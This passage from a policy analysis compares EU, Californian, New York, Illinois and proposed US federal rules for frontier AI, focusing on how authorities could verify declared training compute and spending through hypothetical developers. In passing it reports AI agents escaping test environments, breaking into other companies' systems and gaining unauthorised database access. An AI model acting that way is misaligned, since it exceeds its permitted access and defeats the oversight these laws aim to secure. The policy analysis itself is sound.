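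Alder might have a reasonable case. The legal test is whether its model matches or exceeds the most advanced models, a standard that rises over time, and the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. But compute alone would not decide the question, as Anthropic's smaller frontier models of 2026 showed. Alder could not rely on its safeguards either, because the Commission regards safeguards as managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

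The extra duties continue while the Commission considers Alder's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send Alder a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the duties stop, but Alder must notify again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Developers do not have to report such a model, because compute is currently the only trigger for a notice, apart from the rule for modified models. As training becomes more efficient, the Commission will have to find more of these models on its own or lower the threshold, which the Act allows.

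### Who receives the figures

The notice is only one of several channels, and most of the detail stays with the provider until an authority asks for it.

| Recipient | What it receives | Compute and energy |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, by notice | Estimate of training compute and the method behind it | Compute only |
| AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation on design, data, training and tests | Both |
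| Companies that build on the model | Information on its capabilities, limits and integration | Neither required |
| Public | List of systemic-risk models and a summary of each model's training content | Neither required |

The technical documentation set out in Annex XI of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the computational resources used in training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. None of these items covers money. Metered energy use would be a useful check on declared compute. But a provider that does not know the model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used, and the two figures will then agree even if both are wrong.

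Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. The list need not include compute figures. In September 2026 the Commission would not even say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

Article 78 of the Act requires the European Commission to protect intellectual property, trade secrets and public security in the information it collects. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds a procedure for cases that could end in a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as public. It can also release a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest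 in disclosure, after giving the company at least a week to object. The procedure offers more ways to challenge excessive secrecy than Section 705 of the American Defense Production Act, which protects everything unless the president decides otherwise, but it applies only once the Commission has opened a case.

### Testing a declared figure

The Commission's simplest check is to request more information from the provider. Under Article 91, it can request the technical documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance, which could include Alder's chip logs and records of synthetic data. The Commission cannot use the article to question Alder's cloud company or chip supplier, whose records would be harder for Alder to falsify.

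The AI Office can also examine the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may do this if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The implementing regulation allows access to the source code, weights and hosting systems, and to everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

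These powers are better suited to testing what a model can do than to auditing how it was trained. With the weights, the Office could count Alder's 150 billion parameters, one of the two numbers in the usual formula for training compute. It could not determine the number of training tokens from the weights, let alone the 3 trillion that Alder discarded. The Office would depend on Alder's logs for those figures, and neither article expressly provides for a visit to the data centre where the training took place.

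Outside experts can prompt an investigation. The Commission has recruited 60 independent specialists to a scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. Under *Article 90*, the panel can also send an alert when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, so an alert could identify a training run that nobody declared. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a majority of the panel's members must support an alert. That is at least 31 people if all 60 seats are filled. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf.

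People closer to the work have other fire alarms. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge, and another for companies that build on a provider's model. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about model providers' duties, so an outsider who suspected Alder of hiding a run would have no formal route. The anonymous channel is probably the most useful for monitoring compute, because an engineer who knew about the discarded tokens could tell the Office exactly which records to request.

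Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined just for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If Alder had a turnover of €200 million, its maximum fine would be €15 million, while a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission has five years to act, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings.

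### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission began using these powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely right, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and saw the process firsthand.

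Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to companies including developers of some of the world's most advanced models, and asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the figure of more than 30 companies to safety and security, and adds that some were Chinese. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right.

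Neither account mentions a question about FLOP, chips or energy. Mätzler reports that the Office expected providers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, and that providers with such models received additional questions. A provider could hardly check the criteria without estimating its compute, but the Office may have accepted the answer without asking for the calculation.

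The Commission's public statements have also focused on behaviour. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By October it was reviewing companies' replies to its requests, which Arab48 noted did not in themselves imply an infringement or a penalty.

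That same summer, the EU amended the Act through a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Article 52 or to the powers to request information, evaluate models and impose fines, so Alder's duties are unchanged. The original Act already gave models on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

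### What Parliament learns, and who checks

The European Parliament helped write the threshold into law, but it does not receive the notices. The AI Office must inform the member states' board when it acts on an alert from the scientific panel, and the Commission tells the board about fines as appropriate. The articles on notices, requests, evaluations and fines contain no similar duty to inform Parliament. Its members can question the Commission and read the published list, which may not include compute figures.

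Parliament has more influence over the rules than over individual cases. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, but Parliament can block the change. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to report to Parliament by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. That report could come three years after the first notices arrived, and members would be judging the Office's work largely from the Commission's own account.

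It is doubtful that the Office could test Alder's figure today. One competent engineer could check the arithmetic in an afternoon, but establishing that the logs are complete would take people who understand large training clusters, and they would have to rely on records that Alder controls. The Commission's visible investments are mostly in testing models. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as lead scientific adviser to the AI Office, and it can hire independent experts for evaluations. It is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on providers' word alone, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would help the Office decide whether a model is dangerous. They could also expose a model whose abilities seem too great for its declared compute, but that would be weak evidence because training methods differ so much in efficiency.

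### Objections from both sides

Developers' best-known complaint concerns the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, PPC Land reported. The Commission replies that companies may show compliance in other ways, but it warns in its guidelines that those that have not signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

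The code covers compute mainly as a resource for safety. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must give the people who manage systemic risk adequate staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum share, but the commitment gives the Office a reason to ask how a company divides its computing power between safety and other work, which can't be determined from the total compute used for training.

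The Commission first proposed to treat models as general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records, but raised the threshold to 10^23 after a consultation. It explained that academic and non-profit researchers, whom the law was not meant to cover, had built several of the smaller models on which it based the first figure. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but defends it as a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

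Civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights, attacked the simplification package as a retreat from protections the EU had only just adopted. The European Commission answered that consultations in 2025 had revealed practical problems it had to fix for the Act to work. That answer is more convincing for high-risk systems, to which the delay applies, than for frontier models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the existing rules are sufficient for frontier models because they cover a model's whole life and the Office can draw on its 60 experts. No published case has yet tested that claim on a disputed compute figure.

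## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, but does not require developers to tell the state how much compute they used. The law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers work out for themselves whether it covers them, publish their safety policies and send some confidential reports to the state's emergency office. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. Both will require the largest developers to identify themselves, and Illinois will also require yearly audits.

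### Who SB 53 covers

The Act's full text appears in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. It must count the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

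This counting rule is much shorter than the European one and does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate training text with an older model. The first two add up to 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold, and the third would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26. The Commission's guidelines would normally include the third. The developer could plausibly leave it out under California's rule and conclude that the Act did not apply.

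The revenue test exempts well-funded companies with little revenue as well as small ones. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and use it only internally. It would have to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the state would not require it to have a safety policy or file regular reports. The Act's civil penalties also apply only to large developers.

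When SB 53 passed, outside analysts estimated that only a few models had crossed its threshold of 10^26 FLOP (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) still counted a handful in mid-2026, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those projections may prove too high if developers keep getting better results from less compute. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new model only if that model is above the threshold, even if they have already trained larger ones. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that. If so, SB 53 did not require reports on them.

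### What companies publish and what they file

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework covers ten topics, including security for model weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models inside the company. The law sets no standards for the content, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. But a company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in this category.

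When any frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a shorter transparency report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The Act includes no procedure for the state to request that version, though the Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit.

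Large developers send two kinds of report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as fires and earthquakes. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its frontier models. It is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. Because the public transparency report is due only when a model is released, this summary may be the only official notice that a powerful unreleased model exists. The office must restrict the summary to staff with a specific need to know.

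The second is a report of a "critical safety incident", due within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An agent that escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems would therefore usually not count, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. After several such break-ins in 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

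Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written after the law took effect, reported that the office's official filing system was not yet available and that companies had to use contact details on the office's website instead.

### What reaches the legislature

California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request state documents, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports. Instead, the legislature gets three annual reports, starting on 1 January 2027. In two of them, the emergency office must describe the incidents it has reviewed and the Attorney General must describe whistleblowers' reports, using anonymised and aggregated information. With so few companies covered, an account of two or three incidents would either reveal who was involved or leave out most of what legislators want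 to know.

The emergency office and the Attorney General may also forward individual incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Neither that permission nor the rules for the annual reports mention the internal-use summaries. Legislators may therefore learn least about the models the public cannot see. In California the officials who hold the reports decide what to pass on, whereas Congress gave its intelligence committees a right to be "fully and currently informed".

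The third annual report, from the Department of Technology, recommends whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing the difficulty of checking compute, which it leaves to later legislation to solve.

### No figure for compute or money

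SB 53 does not require developers to report their training compute, number of chips or spending to any official. The only computing costs the legislature is due to receive are the state's own, in a report on a proposed public cluster called CalCompute, and that report depends on a budget appropriation. The Act's findings mention a need to "track the frontier" of AI research, but the state has to do so without required reports of training compute, the measure the Act uses to define a frontier model.

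The Act has no register of developers either. A company in effect identifies itself by publishing a framework, but the state has nothing to check if a company publishes none. Officials could start with revenue, since few AI companies earn more than $500 million a year and many of those publish accounts. They would then have to show that a particular training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. They could roughly estimate a released model's training compute from its prices, speed and test scores, but would probably need a tip about a model used only internally.

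The best tip that a company had crossed the threshold and hidden it would come from an engineer with access to the training logs. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and such an engineer may not qualify. But *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that an older California law protects every employee in the state who reports a suspected breach of a statute to the government. An engineer who reasonably believed that the company had hidden the crossing could rely on that law, though a contractor might not be able to.

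### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning behind this light approach. Rules written too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave society exposed, so SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. Because companies have most of the expertise, they design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons for them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

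A year after California's law passed, the evidence of risk had grown considerably. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The means of checking companies' claims were less developed. In the view of Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide which companies to cover, how much detail a framework needs and how to sort incident reports. They want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

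*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the California law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but it gives the emergency office no power to inspect a company or question its staff, which supports ARI's criticism. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 and then removed it from the final text. A company now only has to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators.

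California began to regulate AI auditors in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary state credential for independent verifiers, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that neither law requires developers to be audited. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The registration rule was due to apply from 2029, but Newsom ordered agencies to speed up parts of both laws.

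On 18 November, Newsom released a much stronger plan, on which four experts had advised. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training and use, and the state could limit the use of AI to develop more AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would also have to disclose the computing resources they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes this as a quarterly report on how each company divides its computing power.

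That report would be the first in any of the three states to cover compute directly, but its usefulness would depend on its form. If a company reported only that 20 per cent of its computing went to AI systems doing research, officials could not tell whether that meant 10,000 chips or 100,000. They would also need the total, and a definition of AI research that companies could not evade by relabelling their work. The figures would cover the whole company, so they might not show which models had passed 10^26 FLOP.

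None of this is law yet. Legislators return on 7 December 2026, and an ordinary bill passed next year would not take effect until January 2028. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has endorsed the plan's standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin observes that Becerra did not mention the cap on AI research by AI, the measure for which the compute reports matter most.

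### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds for compute and revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended final version in March 2026. The main institutional difference is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office can make rules. Depending on how far that power extends, the office might be able to ask for more information without new legislation. Large developers must also give the office a disclosure statement that identifies the company and its owners.

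Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), annual statements of a company's identity, ownership and contacts begin in 2027, and safety frameworks, incident reports and audits begin in 2028.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with most duties from 2028 |
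| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Developers identify themselves | No separate duty | Disclosure statement | Annual disclosure statement |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

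An ownership statement would show officials who controls a developer, which is useful when investors, cloud providers and AI companies own parts of one another. It would also give the state a list of companies to contact. But a company files only if it accepts that it has crossed the threshold. Otherwise, the state still has to prove how much compute the company used. Published summaries of the two laws mention no duty to report compute use or training costs.

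The Illinois audits may help more. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says that auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and must judge whether the company substantially complies with the Act. An auditor can hardly judge compliance without asking which models the Act covers, and so may look at training records. It is less clear whether officials will see the full results, because one National Law Review article says the state receives the full audit report and the other says it receives only a redacted version. With the redacted version, the state would know little more than the public, which receives the same document.

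WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the technology industry group TechNet opposed the audits because it thought they would force private firms to make highly subjective judgments. That worry is reasonable where a framework contains only vague promises, but it applies much less to compute, because an auditor with the logs can check the arithmetic. Auditors' dependence on their clients is a greater concern. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The November plan suggests that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies.

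CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protections found in most similar frameworks. The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, has nonetheless invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

### Duplication, expertise and evidence

Opponents of state regulation argue that AI models cross state borders and that overlapping rules could change how companies build them. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, warns that developers cannot afford 50 different training runs, and that people outside the regulating states would be harmed by any delay. The California, New York and Illinois laws mostly require documents, and one training run can supply the facts for all three. The objection would be more powerful against laws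 that dictated how to train a model.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three laws' definitions and requirements nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI welcomed the emerging pattern as "reverse federalism", in which states create a national standard. The deadlines differ, but a company can meet all of them by reporting most incidents within 72 hours, and those that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) adds that all three states can accept compliance with a substantially equivalent federal standard in place of some of their own duties. Congress could also replace the state laws entirely.

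States could further reduce duplication by sharing what they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential AI safety reports securely. New York's choice of supervisor would make that easier, though each additional recipient would increase the risk of a leak.

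The complaint about expertise is harder to answer. Critics say states lack the national security knowledge needed to judge biological or nuclear risks, and an emergency office is unlikely to have people who can read a training cluster's logs. Few people are qualified, and companies recruit them too. Michael Chen, who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, has since joined California's emergency office, while another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic. Wiblin, who supports the November plan, concedes that there are still too few independent evaluators to audit every major developer in depth, and urges legislators to fund the agencies properly.

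Supporters reply that the states are collecting evidence that federal law does not yet require. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, though the think tank is generally wary of regulation. CSIS describes the states as testing rules and says their experience should inform a national law. Supporters' strongest example is models that a company uses internally but never releases. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require safety frameworks to cover these models, which the federal government's voluntary pre-release tests can miss.

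That evidence concerns risks and incidents. It could help Congress decide how quickly companies should report a dangerous failure, but not whether 10^26 FLOP is still a sensible threshold. To judge the threshold, legislators would need to know how much compute was used for models above and below it, and developers do not have to report on the models below it at all.

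## The FRONTIER Act and what Congress would learn from it

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would sort AI developers by how much money they spend and how much compute they use. It would also let licensed verifiers see the largest companies' unredacted records. But no company would have to report its total compute or spending, and Congress would mostly receive anonymised accounts of safety incidents. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Trahan is now rewriting it, after the November elections gave her party control of both houses from January.

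### Compute first, then money

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. As in California, the Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data. It sorts these companies into three tiers based on their own and their affiliates' revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

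| Tier | Revenue in 36 months | AI development spending in 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Public report on each new frontier model; notice of serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Registration, published safety framework, yearly audit, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
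| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Licensed verifier, with an assessment at least every six months |

A company must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to move up a tier. One that spent $12 billion but earned only $4 billion would be classed as "large" rather than "very large" and would not need a licensed verifier. A start-up funded entirely by investors would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent, though the revenue threshold of $50 million over three years is much lower than California's $500 million in one year.

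The spending test cannot make up for a weak compute threshold, because it applies only to companies that have already crossed 10^26. A developer could spend $15 billion on models that each used slightly less compute and remain outside the Act. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them, which is strange when capable models need less and less compute. To lower the compute threshold to the 10^25 that Anthropic recommends, Congress would have to pass another law.

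### What counts as spending

The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, whether a company's accounts record a cost at once or spread it over several years. The definition is broad enough to include chips, researchers' pay and failed experiments. A contract for future computing does not count until the company has paid for it or owes the money.

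Suppose that Cedar, an invented company, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earned $6 billion in the past 36 months. In the same period it spent:

- $5.0 billion on chips, bought 18 months ago, which spend 60 per cent of their time on training and research and 40 per cent serving customers;
- $3.0 billion on rented computing for training;
- $2.8 billion on research staff, data, security and evaluation.

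If the full price of the chips counts, Cedar's total is $10.8 billion and it is a very large developer. If only 60 per cent of the price counts, the total is $8.8 billion and Cedar is a large developer. An accountant who spread the price evenly over five years would have charged $1.5 billion so far, for a total of $7.3 billion.

The bill rules out the accountant's method, but it does not explain how to divide the cost of equipment that has two uses. Cedar would reach $10 billion if it attributed 84 per cent of the chips to development, and it would choose the percentage itself. Even if Cedar chose correctly, it could fall a tier in a year and a half without changing its models, because the chip purchase will then drop out of the 36-month window.

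A rival draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball counts spending that is recognised under standard American accounting rules and "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development. "Predominantly" suggests a yes-or-no test for each item, which Cedar's chips would pass at 60 per cent. But under the accounting rules, only part of the chips' price might count at first.

The bill also defines affiliates loosely. It describes companies that control one another "through an intermediary", so a parent that owned an AI laboratory directly might argue that its own spending did not count. Ball's draft covers both direct and indirect control and sets the threshold at 25 per cent of voting interests.

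### From the developer to the verifier

The Act would put the closest scrutiny in the hands of independent verification organisations, private bodies with a licence from the Under Secretary. For a very large developer, the process would run as follows:

1. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends an assessment to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. It must describe any important limit on its access.
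3. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the Under Secretary its own summary, with the verifier's opinion.

These assessments would go directly to the government, whereas the White House accord sends auditors' findings to a company's board. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model.

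Verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, which they can do without an exact FLOP count. A verifier would probably see Cedar's training logs, but the bill doesn't require it to calculate the total compute from them.

Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed this model of verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite rules. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that enough competent verifiers exist. Its own plan for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have government examiners do the verification until a healthy market of verifiers develops.

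ARI's doubt is well founded, and the bill's legal protections add to it. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity should encourage organisations to enter a small and risky market, but it would make losing a licence the main penalty for careless work. Developers would also choose their own verifiers, and the bill leaves most of the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

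The Under Secretary's office would have to be built from scratch. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, compares the July bill with its sponsors' June 2026 draft, which authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts. The July bill creates the post of Under Secretary in a one-sentence definition, and the only funding it provides is a fee to cover the cost of registering developers.

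The first assessments could also take years to arrive. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due that December. If the first licence followed in March 2028, existing very large developers could wait until March 2029 to hire a verifier, who might not report until September 2029.

### What the states and the public would see

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, companies' summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the verifiers' assessments. It is unclear whether they would get those assessments in full, because one clause lets them receive the reports that verifiers submit, while another has developers send them the redacted version.

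Developers could redact an assessment to protect trade secrets, security, safety measures or personal privacy, and would have to explain why. If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the original in private. An unjustified redaction could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. Journalists, researchers and members of Congress could not start a review themselves.

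The yearly audits of large developers have no such review, and the bill's rules for sharing them conflict. A developer must send the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the audit report, but another clause requires it to hand over the unredacted version of anything it publishes with redactions. If the second clause takes precedence, Commerce would see the full report.

The bill exempts verifiers' assessments and supporting papers from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets anyone request government records. It does not exempt incident reports or the summaries of internal risks. To withhold those, Commerce would have to rely case by case on the law's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. The bill does not mention state public-records laws, so a requester might seek a copy from a state attorney general.

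### Who would check the tier

Every large developer would have to file a yearly registration statement with the Under Secretary, who would publish a list of the companies that had filed. The statement would cover the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. It would not cover training compute, chips, spending, revenue, or whether the company considers itself large or very large.

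If Cedar settled on $8.8 billion, it could therefore register, skip the licensed verifier and never show anyone the calculation. Its yearly auditor would have access to company records, but only to judge whether Cedar followed its own safety framework. The Under Secretary has no express power to inspect a company's accounts or training logs to check its tier. The Attorney General could sue for penalties of up to $1 million for each day without a verifier, but would first need a reason to suspect a mistake.

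An accountant at Cedar could supply that reason, at some personal risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, points out that the June draft protected whistleblowers across the industry and that the July bill dropped those protections. The bill's confidential channel lets the public report safety incidents, but not disputed spending totals. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects to the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

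Commerce could close part of the gap without new legislation. The bill lets the Under Secretary add items by regulation to the summaries that very large developers file after each assessment, and those could include compute and spending totals. The rule would not reach a company that had wrongly placed itself in a lower tier. Reaching such a company would require Congress to add the totals to the registration statement and give someone the power to check them.

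### What would reach Congress

Congress would receive three kinds of report. In one, starting in January 2028, the Under Secretary would describe each year's safety incidents in anonymised, aggregated form, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The bill does not require figures on compute, spending or the number of companies in each tier.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for verifiers. It would count the licensed verifiers and assess their capacity and independence from the AI industry. To compare capacity with demand, it would need to know how many very large developers there are, and it might then ask how Commerce had arrived at that number. The report would not cover what developers spend.

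Congress would get the most detailed information in an emergency. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended or restricted a model after deciding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, four congressional committees would receive the order within three days, with the reasons and any technical assessment. The order would name the developer and the model.

An attorney general in a participating state would routinely receive more information than Congress. The bill does not give any committee the assessments or the internal-risk summaries. It also does not require Commerce to keep any committee "fully and currently informed", which the law once required for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote.

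### Rival designs

ARI's plan would give the government regular information about the use of AI to do AI research, which the July bill barely covers. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports with auditable figures and an account of how much humans still supervise the work, and would report important changes within four business days. A team of federal examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the biggest banks, would inspect each company, and the government would publish an annual report of combined results.

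The plan applies to developers that have passed 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory without customers. The regulator would adjust the compute threshold as it became less reliable and eventually replace it with a capability test. The plan's weak point is staffing, as it is for the states.

The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July, sets its thresholds in dollars rather than FLOP. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system if the computing to train it would cost over $100 million at American cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At an assumed $2 per hour for an H100-class chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7.2 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent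 utilisation. If the price halved, the same money would buy 1.44 × 10^26 operations, so a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper.
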